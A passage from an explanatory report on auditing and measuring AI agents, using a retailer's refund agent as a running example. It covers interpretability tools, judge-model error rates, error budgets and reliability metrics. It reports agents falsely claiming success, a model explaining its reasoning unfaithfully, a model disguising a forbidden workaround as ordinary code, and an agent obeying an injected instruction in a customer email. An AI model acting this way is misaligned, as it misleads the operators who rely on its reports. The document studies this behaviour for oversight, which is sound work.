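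The model described a correct way to add, which it had no doubt read many times in its training data, but the researchers found a different method inside the model. If a retailer asks its agent afterwards why it paid a $180 refund, the agent may likewise give the usual explanation for such a refund. The addition example covers only explanations given after the event, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. The experiment didn't test a chain of thought that the model needed to reach its answer.

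To trace the sum, the researchers trained a simpler substitute for parts of the model, with features that are easier for people to interpret, and mapped how those features influenced one another. They checked the map by suppressing features in the real model and observing the effect. They judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the computation, and a person could need hours to understand how the model processed a few dozen words. The refund agent's prompt, with its policy, tools, order and email, might be thousands of words long.

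*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a newer method that is quicker to apply. It translates the activations at a given layer into a list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activations *h*ₗ at layer *l* would change the final layer's activations, at that position and all later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, *J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final/∂*h*ₗ]. To get the list for new activations, they multiply the activations by *J*ₗ and then apply the model's usual step for turning final activations into words.

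The list can include words that appear in neither the input nor the output. While a model read suspicious search results, the lens showed it identifying them as a prompt injection, which is text planted to give the model instructions. In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". When the researchers suppressed this whole set of representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

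The lens might help answer the question that replay left open about the refund. If "injection" or "fake" appeared as the model read the customer's email, the model had probably registered the sentence as suspicious and complied anyway. If "promise" appeared, it had more likely treated the sentence as information. A word on the list needn't have affected the outcome, so the investigator would still have to suppress the word's representation and see whether the refund changed.

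In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers expect it to capture the underlying structure only approximately. Anthropic says the representations it finds aren't involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts, so if the $180 came from a routine misreading of the order, the lens might show nothing useful. The success rate of about a quarter is for the earlier tracing method and may not hold for the lens.

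Both methods require the model's weights, so in practice the provider can use them on a commercial model but its customers can't. Anyone can use them on open models. The website Neuronpedia offers lens readings for several, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example. A retailer that runs an open model could try the lens itself with expert help, but one that rents its model has to ask the provider, which has an interest in the answer.

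### What it would cost to log activations

A retailer with its own model might consider logging the activations and leaving the analysis for later. Take a model with 80 layers and 8,192 values per layer, at two bytes per value, roughly the dimensions of a 70-billion-parameter open model. Each token needs

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB.

Recording the internal activity of a long coding run of 100,000 tokens would take up 131 GB, while its text would fit in about 400 kilobytes. If a refund run averages 5,000 tokens, the retailer's 20,000 runs would add 131 TB every 28 days. The chained audit log for the same period takes about 20 megabytes. The estimates for internal activity include only one list of values per layer, leaving out the intermediate results within each layer that some methods need.

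The retailer can avoid nearly all of this by keeping the model's weights instead. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they take up about 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, little more than the activations from one long run. If the retailer also has the exact tokens, an investigator can feed them back through the model and recompute the activations for the few runs in dispute. Small rounding differences matter less than in a replay, because every token comes from the record and the model can't generate different ones.

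A third option is to store only the lens's reading. The ten highest-ranked words at each layer, at four bytes per word, take up 3,200 bytes per token, or 320 MB for the long run. That could suit a company that wants to monitor its agent as it works, but the record would depend on one imperfect method. An investigator with a better lens in 2028 could use it only if the company had also kept the model.

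Only the provider could do any of this for a rented model. OpenAI says it is investigating activation-based monitoring, among other alternatives, as Astra's text becomes less informative.

### What an auditor may infer from a passage of reasoning

How much an auditor can conclude depends on whether the model had to reason in writing to act as it did. Suppose she starts by assuming a 50% chance that the sentence about the colleague caused the refund. Suppose also that a model mentions such a sentence in 25% of the cases where it was the cause (the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and in 5% of the cases where it wasn't (an invented figure). The second row of the table instead uses the rates of METR's detector, as if the model had needed to work out the instruction in writing.

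| | Chance that it was the cause if the text shows its influence | Chance if the text doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The model could follow it at once | 83% | 44% |
| The model had to work it out in writing | 96% | 0.7% |

The exact figures would differ for another model and task, but the pattern should hold. Evidence in the text is useful in both cases, but its absence is very informative in the second case and almost uninformative in the first.

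If the text admits a motive, the auditor can give it considerable weight. "A colleague promised the mixer, so I'll refund that" is strong evidence that the model had read the sentence about the promise and connected it with the amount, and ordinary training gives the model no reason to invent such an admission. She should still check that the passage isn't just a quotation from the email and that the request that followed matches the text, since a model may consider an idea and then drop it. If much depends on the answer, she can run a replay without the sentence to test whether the admitted motive made a difference.

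**If the text denies a motive**, she learns that the model had taken in the factor, which silence wouldn't have shown. "The customer mentions a promise, but I'll go by the policy" rules out the theory that a filter removed the customer's sentence before the model could read it, but the sentence may still have influenced the model. Here the log refutes the denial, because the model then requested $180 although the policy covers only the damaged kettle. Where the action fits the denial, only a replay can provide much of a check. A denial may also take the form of a harmless description. In OpenAI's coding tests, Astra tended to present a forbidden workaround as an ordinary way of organising the code, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the rule.

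**If the written reasoning doesn't mention a suspected factor**, the auditor should first check whether she has the full text. The model that wrote a summary may have left the factor out, and only the provider can read an encrypted block. If the full text doesn't mention a simple factor like the colleague's promise, the omission is only weak evidence that the factor played no part. It isn't evidence of concealment either, because the model may not have needed to write the thought down. The omission is much stronger evidence against a plan that would have taken many steps, such as splitting a large refund across several orders to stay below the approval limit, provided that tests have shown that this particular model can't manage such a plan without written reasoning.

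## How to decide whether a run succeeded

A retailer that wants to report its share of good runs has to judge all 20,000, so it can't spend a day on each one, as an auditor can on a single disputed refund. It needs a rule for what counts as a good run and information to apply the rule to. That information can come from the agent's own report, error and health signals, a judge model (a language model that reads the transcript and grades the run), a single check of the system the agent acted on, or monitoring of that system until a deadline.

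These sources can disagree about the same run. Suppose the refund agent sends $80 to a customer who has closed her card account, and the bank returns the money two days later. The agent reports a refund, and no call produces an error. The judge reads a transcript that ends with a confirmation, and someone who checks the payments company's ledger that afternoon sees that $80 went out. Only a program that checks the ledger for several days would detect that the customer never got her money.

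### Five verdicts on the same runs

*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) compared all five sources on a live service that stores data at several independently run sites. Agents built on seven models had to copy a file to a named site or delete a file from every site. Changes take time to spread between sites, so the service may accept a copy request well before the file arrives.

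Before each run, the researchers set what they call a completion contract. It states a condition that a program can check, a deadline, who has to meet it (here, the agent) and what happens if the agent misses it. For copying, the target site had to hold the expected number of bytes within 30 seconds. A separate program with read-only access checked the condition every three seconds and didn't show the agent the results. Its verdict was "fulfilled", "violated" or, if it couldn't read enough to decide, "not determined".

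Of 56 ordinary copying runs, 33 met the condition and 23 failed. The researchers delayed the transfer by 35 seconds in another 56 runs, all of which failed. Of 56 deletion runs, 40 succeeded and 16 failed.

| Source of the verdict | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Delayed copies accepted (of 56) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
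| Error and health signals | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Judge model | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| One look when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Observation until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' false reports rarely came from failing to check. In 20 of the 21 ordinary copying runs with a false report, the agent had looked at the service first. Six times it found nothing at the target and reported success anyway. Five times it assumed the file had arrived because a transfer job had been submitted successfully, and four times it read the folder's total size instead of the file's. In the other five runs, the file arrived too late (a separate count in the paper gives four).

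Health monitoring did worst on the delayed copies, because every call succeeded and every component was working.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with a fixed prompt, accepted none of the 23 failed copies, but it also accepted only 13 of the 33 successful ones. It accepted no deletions and gave no usable verdict in 44 of those 56 runs, so the fact that it accepted no failed deletions is little evidence that it can detect them.

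A single check of the service was nearly perfect for copying, but it counted more than half of the failed deletions as successes. An operator therefore can't assume a check that works for one operation will work for another.

The last row contains only zeros because the researchers compared the other sources against this method. The table shows how far those sources depart from the chosen condition, but not whether the condition was a good one. Whether a run counts as a success also depends heavily on the deadline. By the researchers' figures, all 56 ordinary copies would have failed with a ten-second deadline, and 20 would have failed with a 40-second deadline.

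### Making the agent wait for the verdict

Orzechowski and colleagues reran the tasks with the checking program in control, so that an agent's report of success went out only after a "fulfilled" verdict. If the agent had sent no valid request, the system reran the agent with the correct target. If the request was valid but the service was slow, the system waited. It allowed up to three cycles and about two minutes.

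Of 112 copying runs, 109 ended in an accepted report, and later observations contradicted none of them. With 109 reports, the true rate of contradictions could still be as high as 3.4%. The other three runs, all with the added delay, were marked as unverified. In 29 of the 56 ordinary runs, the first attempt failed and a later one succeeded. The records kept the missed deadlines, so an operator could still count how often the agent was late. All 50 deletion runs that met the starting conditions also succeeded.

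The extra attempts raised spending on the model by 5% to 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the two models with directly comparable bills. The checking itself took little computing power, since a program monitoring 100 contracts at once used about a third of one processor core.

Telling the agents the exact target, condition and deadline also helped. In a single-day comparison, it reduced failures from 23 of 56 to eight. The agents still reported six of those eight failures as complete, so better instructions didn't remove the need for an outside check.

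The evidence covers two tasks, one service and one kind of added fault. The condition was also narrow, because a file with the right length and the wrong contents would pass. The agents' mistakes were unintentional, and the study didn't test an agent that deliberately tried to pass the check without doing the task.

A refund is harder to check than a copied file because the researchers knew the file's size before the run began. The retailer can check that the order has exactly one refund, that it went to the original card, and that the bank didn't return it within five days. But the $180 refund for the undamaged mixer would pass those checks. To catch that error, the retailer would also have to check the amount against a source other than the agent, such as a form on which the customer selects the damaged item.

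### Agents that report success falsely

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) calls it a false success when an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows that it hasn't. An operator who relies on agents' reports will record each false success as a false pass, meaning a failed run counted as good.

Advani examined 9,876 published runs of simulated customer service tasks by eight model families. False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 48% in the retail tasks. Because most runs succeeded, false successes were about one in ten of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to infer in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking.

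In telephone-support tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks could also check the state of the system, which may have kept the agent's claims accurate. But this was the only setting where the customer could do so, and it had just 15 false successes, so other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

Advani identified these claims by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed". Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels they checked. In a second test, AppWorld, agents recorded success or failure in a database, so the labels didn't depend on wording. Agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs where they made an explicit claim. That figure comes from older models and leaves out agent designs that always report success, so it isn't a general rate.

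Agents also sometimes reach a goal without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models acting in simulated physical environments. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them.

### How often judge models are wrong

Many operators can't define a success condition for every task, so they have a judge model read the transcripts and decide whether each run succeeded. Even when the transcripts are accurate, the judges' error rates vary widely.

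In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail cases and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model, to judge them. When the judge read a case twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with a check of the final database in only 56.2% of cases, so its consistency was not evidence of accuracy. Two people labelled 120 of the cases. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels imply that about 43% of cases failed and that the judge passed more than 90% of those.

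In 11 of the labelled cases, the agent had made a change that the company's policy prohibited, such as cancelling a booking it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The strongest judge that Im tried passed six without the policy. With the policy, it correctly failed all 11 but also failed most of the correct cases. A simple rule that compared whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred also caught all 11, but this is weak evidence for the rule because these cases were defined partly by an unexpected change.

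Newer judges still make many mistakes. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had them grade code changes from 35 agents and checked the grades against software test results.

| Judge | Failed changes accepted (median across agents) | Successful changes rejected (median across agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

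Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the tests. Another model disputed the test result for 23% of a sample of changes that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the average rates by only two to four percentage points.

A judge's mistakes can also favour some agents over others. On the same tasks, Li found that judges accepted the failures of the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the weaker half. A retailer that upgrades its agent could therefore measure an improvement larger than the real one. Evidence that judges favour models from their own family is mixed. Of 14 comparisons in another dataset, two suggested favouritism, one suggested the reverse, and the rest were inconclusive.

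Confident language misleads judge models too. In Advani's tests, five judges could barely distinguish false successes from real ones. The score was the chance that a method rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple statistical classifier that counted words and phrases scored about 0.83. When each method could flag 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and it did much worse when trained on airline cases and tested on retail ones.

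Combining judges won't necessarily help. In *GAUGE* (2026), the average of four judges put closely matched agents in the wrong order 31% of the time, the same rate as the best single judge, because the judges made the same mistakes.

Judges have done better when given a specific list of what a good result contains. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge with a list of subgoals for each task agreed closely with human raters. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) used a detailed rubric for 80 computer tasks. Its judge passed none that people had failed, but rejected five of the 20 that people had passed. Advani's judges still did poorly with the full specification, so a retailer should measure its own judge's errors however good the rubric looks.

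The verdict on a run should also take the judge's findings into account. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied their own company's food-ordering agent. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers found 23 defects. In a larger set of conversations, the judge had often detected such problems, including orders that went wrong at the confirmation step. But its scoring form had no category for them, so it scored nearly all of them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

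### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Suppose the refund agent fails in 100 of its 20,000 runs, or 0.5%. The retailer's judge misses 20% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good runs, which is far better than most of the judges above. It flags 80 of the 100 failures and 398 of the 19,900 good runs. Only about one in six of these 478 flags marks a real failure, and the measured failure rate is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate.

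Let *f* be the true failure rate, *m* the share of failures that the judge misses, and *a* the share of good runs that it flags. The measured rate *r* is then

*r* = *f*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *f*)*a*.

Solving for *f* gives the correction:

*f* = (*r* − *a*) / (1 − *m* − *a*).

In the example, (0.0239 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.02) = 0.0039 / 0.78 = 0.005, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction for success rates. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

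The retailer can estimate *m* and *a* by having people grade a sample of runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge passes 20 of 100 runs that the graders call failures, *m* is about 20%. If it flags ten of 500 that they call good, *a* is about 2%. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten failures and ten successes, then dividing the remaining checks between the two in the way that narrows the final range most.

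When failures are rare, the uncertainty in these estimates can be as large as the failure rate itself. Ten flags in 500 good runs are compatible with a false-alarm rate from 1.1% to 3.6%. With those values, the formula gives a true failure rate between zero and about 1.6%, even if *m* is exactly right. A retailer aiming for at most 1% couldn't tell whether it had met its target. To estimate *a* to within 0.1 percentage points, it would need to check about 75,000 good runs, several times as many as it has in a month.

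As Zhang and colleagues point out, if the judge flags nothing, the measured rate of zero contains no information about the true rate, and the formula gives zero or a negative number whatever the agent is doing.

A judge's error rates also don't carry over reliably from one agent to another. When Li used a judge's error rates on an older agent to correct the scores of its successor, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, explain that a judge may do well on short runs and badly on long ones, so its average error depends on how many of each an agent produces. If a new version of the refund agent makes more tool calls per run, last month's values of *m* and *a* may no longer apply.

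Ameur and colleagues recommend that people check a random sample in which every run has a known chance of selection. They can still use the judge's flags to decide which runs to sample more heavily. In the example, an employee could check all 478 flagged runs and a random 500 of the other 19,522. She would find the 80 failures among the flagged runs. Each unflagged run had about a 1 in 39 chance of selection, so she would count each failure in that sample as about 39 failures when estimating the total.

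She will most likely find no failures, because only 20 remain among the unflagged runs. A clean sample of 500 is compatible with a failure rate among them of up to about 0.6%, or 117 runs. The total is then between 80 and 197 failures, or 0.4% to 1% of all runs. This range is much narrower than the formula's and doesn't depend on assumptions about the judge's error rates. However, it requires nearly 1,000 human checks and is valid only if the employee grades correctly.

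### Tasks with no end state to check

Suppose the retailer also uses an agent to advise customers on which mixer to buy. No database contains the right answer, so the retailer has to judge from weaker evidence whether the run succeeded.

The retailer could wait for an outcome, such as whether the customer returns the mixer within 60 days. People also return mixers because they dislike the colour, so the retailer should randomly assign some customers to another source of advice and compare the return rates. The results take two months to arrive, and they can show whether the agent's advice is better on average but not whether a particular answer was good.

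Complaints arrive sooner, but they reveal only failures that somebody notices and minds. A customer who receives $180 for an $80 kettle has little reason to complain. The retailer can use complaints to find problems, but shouldn't treat their absence as evidence of success.

Experts can grade a random sample of answers, though they may disagree. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labelled errors in the same agent runs and gave the same label 86.8% of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most labels recorded no error. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), mistakes in human labels also distort the error rates calculated for a judge. The retailer should therefore have two experts independently grade some of the same answers, and it should publish how often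 they agree.

A reference answer seems to make grading easier. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), human raters checked answers to legal questions against official answers and reached a kappa of 0.88. A judge model agreed with them on 88.3% of the answers, wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Open-ended research has no reference answer, but an expert can at least check parts of the work, such as whether the cited documents exist and contain the figures the agent took from them.

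Some runs will still have no reliable verdict, and the retailer should label them "not determined" instead of forcing a pass or fail. Suppose it finds that 17,000 of 20,000 pieces of advice were good and 400 were bad, and can't decide about the other 2,600. The success rate is then between 85% (if all the undecided cases were bad) and 98% (if all were good). Leaving them out would give 97.7%, which assumes the undecided cases went as well as the others. They may well have gone worse, since a question that is hard for an expert to grade was probably hard for the agent to answer.

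## How to set a service-level objective for an agent

Once the retailer has a way to judge runs, it can decide what to count, how many failures to accept and what to do when the agent exceeds that number. Google advises teams to specify the outcome that matters to users before they choose a way to measure it. For the refund agent, the outcome might be that the customer gets the right amount. The retailer could measure this by reading the payments ledger the same evening or by waiting five days to see whether any payments are returned, and the two methods could give different scores for the same runs.

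### Candidate indicators for the refund agent

The retailer might consider six indicators:

| Indicator | Good events (numerator) | All events (denominator) | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome | Runs that end in the correct refund, a correct refusal or a proper referral | All runs | Payments ledger, order records, and people grading a random sample |
| Action within authority | Refunds within the agent's limit or with an employee's approval | All refunds in the ledger | Payments ledger and the approval program's log |
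| Escalation when required | Cases the agent referred to an employee | Cases the policy required it to refer | People grading a random sample |
| Latency | Runs that answer the customer within ten minutes | All runs | Email server's timestamps |
| Cost | Runs that cost less than 50 cents | All runs | Model provider's usage records, matched by run number |
| Completeness of the audit trail | Payments with a log entry that has every required field | All payments in the ledger | Payments ledger compared with the log |

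The denominators need as much care as the numerators. The retailer's log lists the cases the agent referred but not those it should have, so a person has to read a sample of cases to get the denominator for escalation. An agent that referred every case would score 100%, so the retailer should also count unnecessary referrals. The denominator for the audit trail has to come from the payments company, because payments missing from the retailer's log can't be counted from it. Google acknowledges a similar gap in its example of a data-processing program, where the count omits any records the program didn't detect.

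Google recommends no more than five types of indicator. The retailer could get down to five by treating authority as a hard limit with no permitted failures. Google also suggests setting several thresholds for measures such as latency. The retailer could promise that 90% of customers will get an answer within two minutes and 99% within ten, so that a good typical time doesn't hide a few very long waits.

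A team can set its first target by rounding down its current performance, as Google does when it turns a measured 97.123% into an objective of 97%. Google cautions that current performance may be stricter than users need, and argues that 100% is the wrong target because each further improvement costs more and users notice it less. For the retailer, going from 99.5% to 99.9% would prevent 80 wrong outcomes per 20,000 runs. If each wrong outcome costs $100 on average, the retailer shouldn't spend more than about $8,000 every 28 days on the improvement.

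### Error budgets and burn rates

With an objective of 99.5%, the error budget for 20,000 runs over 28 days is (1 − 0.995) × 20,000 = 100 failures, or about 3.6 a day.

Suppose the agent fails 40 times in the first two days. It has made about 1,429 runs, so 2.8% of them have failed, when the objective allows 0.5%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the burn rate:

2.8% / 0.5% = 5.6.

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 28 days. At 5.6, it lasts 28/5.6 = 5 days, so the retailer has three days left to fix the problem.

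Engineers watch the burn rate over several periods because a short window detects a sudden breakdown and a long one detects a smaller problem that persists. Google's guidance on alerts suggests calling an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of a 30-day error budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a routine ticket if it uses 10% in three days. Each alert also requires a high burn rate over a shorter window, so that it stops soon after the problem does.

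Those figures suit services with far more traffic than the refund agent, which makes about 30 runs an hour. Two failures are 2% of its budget. If failures are independent and evenly spread, an agent exactly on target will have two or more in the same hour about seven times in 28 days, and each time the alert will call out an engineer unnecessarily. The retailer would do better with an urgent alert at ten failures in a day (a burn rate of 2.8), which chance alone would trigger about once in ten months. A second alert at 40 failures in a week (a burn rate of 1.6) would detect an agent that fails six times a day, which would rarely trigger the daily alert but would use up the budget in 17 days.

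These alerts can count only failures the retailer already knows about. If a bank returns a payment after two days, the retailer learns of the failure too late for the daily alert. The retailer may not know the exact monthly total either. If its sampled checks put the total between 80 and 197 failures, the agent may have stayed within its budget or used nearly twice as much.

### When the budget runs out

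Google asks organisations to agree in advance, in a written policy, to use the error budget in their decisions. Without this commitment, the objective is only a reporting metric.

When an error budget runs out, the usual response is to freeze releases. This helps the retailer if a new prompt, tool or model version caused the failures. If a new kind of customer email caused them, a freeze leaves the failing agent running, so the retailer also needs to reduce what the agent does without supervision.

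Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose making this reduction automatic. They define the agent's autonomy as

*a*(*t*) = *g*(*B*(*t*)),

where *B*(*t*) is the remaining budget and *g* is any function that never decreases as the budget grows. The operator expands the agent's autonomy while the budget is healthy, moves it toward human review as the budget shrinks, and stops all expansion when the budget is gone. For example, the refund agent might approve up to $200 alone while more than half the budget remains and up to $100 after that, with an employee approving every refund once the budget is spent.

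The idea has an obvious appeal, since the agent would have to earn its freedom through measured results. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without human review. But the proposal has several problems:

- The remaining budget depends on the date. An agent exactly on target has used half its budget by day 14, so it would lose some autonomy in the second half of every period and regain it on the first day of the next. The retailer can avoid this by using the burn rate over the previous 28 days.
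- Autonomy affects how many failures people find. When employees review more refunds, they discover more mistakes and the budget shrinks faster. When they review fewer, the budget looks healthy and the agent gains more freedom. A random sample of constant size, graded the same way at every level of autonomy, would break this loop.
- Telukunta and colleagues charge invented actions, breaches of policy or authority, and cost overruns to the same budget. A run that costs 60 cents instead of 50 would then count as much as one that discloses a customer's address.
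- Human review needs people. At three minutes per case, reviewing all 714 daily runs would take about 36 hours of work a day. Employees without that time may approve cases unread.

The published evidence doesn't settle whether tying autonomy to a budget reduces failures. Telukunta and colleagues report three studies, which classify past failures, compare the features of 22 tools and rate 35 deployments, but none of them tests this. Reducing autonomy automatically still seems a sensible precaution, but expanding it automatically is harder to defend, because a largely unspent budget may mean only that nobody found the failures.

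### Long tasks and repeated tasks

An average success rate for single steps can make an agent seem much better at whole tasks than it is. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failed step ruins the task. A 100-step task then succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete 99.5% of such tasks, the agent could fail at only about one step in 20,000. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers. Real agents often retry after an error, which helps, but they can also build on an early mistake.

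In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) examined how agents' sequences of actions change when the task stays essentially the same. They reworded instructions, translated them into another language and back, and added irrelevant text. They also changed the environment, such as by reordering database columns or adding decoy functions. Agents with high accuracy were often seriously inconsistent, and those that coped well with rewording tended to fail when the environment changed. A retailer that tests its agent only on reworded emails could therefore miss the effect of a new order format.

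The statistical test is less useful than the measurements. The test assumes that the agent is perfectly consistent, with an average similarity of 1 between its outputs. Since no pair of outputs can score above 1, a single pair that scores lower disproves the assumption. An operator needs to know how inconsistent the agent is, and the estimated similarity is a better measure of that.

An average over tasks also doesn't show whether the same tasks fail each time. For example, agents A and B could both succeed in 80% of runs, where A always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth, while B has an 80% chance of succeeding on each task.

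| | Average success | Succeeds at least once in five tries | Succeeds in all five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |

Researchers call these two measures pass@5 and pass^5. Succeeding at least once is useful for a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works. A customer waiting for a refund gets one attempt, and the retailer can't take back a wrong payment by running the agent again. Agent A is also easier to manage, because the retailer can identify the tasks it fails and send them to employees.

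Current models still succeed repeatedly at the same task much less often than their average success rates suggest. In Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, GPT-5.5, the best of 18 models, completed 52% of office tasks on all five attempts. Toloka sells testing services and ran this test itself, and OpenAI has since released newer models, so the figure is more useful as an illustration than as a current ranking.

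### Accuracy and reliability in 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures of reliability across four dimensions in the study that found wrong charges and refunds to be the most common violation.

| Dimension | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
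| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How many runs break no rule, and how severe the violations are in the others |

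They used the 26 airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. They gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, had a model reword each instruction five times, and asked the agents after each task to rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can approach a task in more ways.

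Newer models were better calibrated, but that didn't always help them identify their own failures. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A retailer therefore shouldn't let the refund agent decide which cases to refer based on its stated confidence.

The latest figures come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists 15 agents.

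| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reliability | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The most accurate agent isn't the most reliable, and on GAIA the researchers found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. But accuracy and reliability are on different scales, so comparing how fast they rise can mislead. An agent that fails all five attempts at a task counts as perfectly consistent, and one that does equally badly with and without broken tools counts as perfectly robust. This helps explain how an agent that fails five tasks in six can score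 0.69. Before launch, a retailer should use the individual measures as minimum requirements, alongside accuracy, and not use the overall score as its objective.

Since the first version of the study, Princeton University has corrected the formula for consistent outcomes, which had scored every task with mixed results as zero. The researchers also closed three routes by which agents could find the GAIA answers. Each benchmark still used only one harness, and a different harness might change the results.

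Even as models improve, two agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as Agent A and Agent B. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this would not apply to a perfect agent, since an agent that always succeeds is also consistent, but they point out that today's models are far from perfect.

### Different users, different reliability

A single score for an agent can also hide differences between its users. Xingyu Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that reliability depends on which requests a user makes and how often. Engineers call this pattern of use the operational profile. Two people can use the same software and have different failure rates because only one of them regularly makes the requests that trigger a fault.

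Suppose 19,000 of the refund agent's runs concern orders with one item and 0.2% of them fail, while 1,000 concern orders with several items and 6% of them fail. That makes 38 + 60 = 98 failures in 20,000 runs, so the retailer meets its objective of 99.5%. But an independent seller who sells only sets of kitchen equipment, so that all her orders have several items, gets correct results just 94% of the time. The retailer could truthfully report a good month even though the agent is unreliable for her.

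Zhao cites a similar effect in tests of GPT-4o, an older model, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asked 90% of their questions from the first set and 10% from the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them about 59% of the time.

He therefore wants each reliability claim to specify the users, the kind of failure, the version of the service and the uncertainty. In his invented example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Its tests give an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate is below the limit but the upper bound is above it, so the company shouldn't accept the model yet.

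Zhao's argument is convincing, but his method is still a research plan that nobody has tested as a whole. It covers language-model services rather than full agents, and it needs a lot of data. If the seller has only 50 refunds a month, a month with no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%. The retailer can reasonably set separate objectives for large groups, such as orders with several items, but not for every seller.

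### Why rare, severe harm doesn't fit an error budget

An error budget counts all failures equally. If the refund agent sent customers' names and addresses to a stranger, the retailer would record one failure and have 99 left in its budget.

A safety score can hide rare, severe failures even if it weights failures by severity. Rabanser and colleagues compute theirs as 1 minus the share of runs with a violation times the average severity of those violations, where the most severe kind counts as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of runs therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that makes a minor mistake in 4%. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide such rare events, and they treat any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

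A retailer might hope that a clean record will show that severe harm is rare enough to ignore. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no incident in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, which is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

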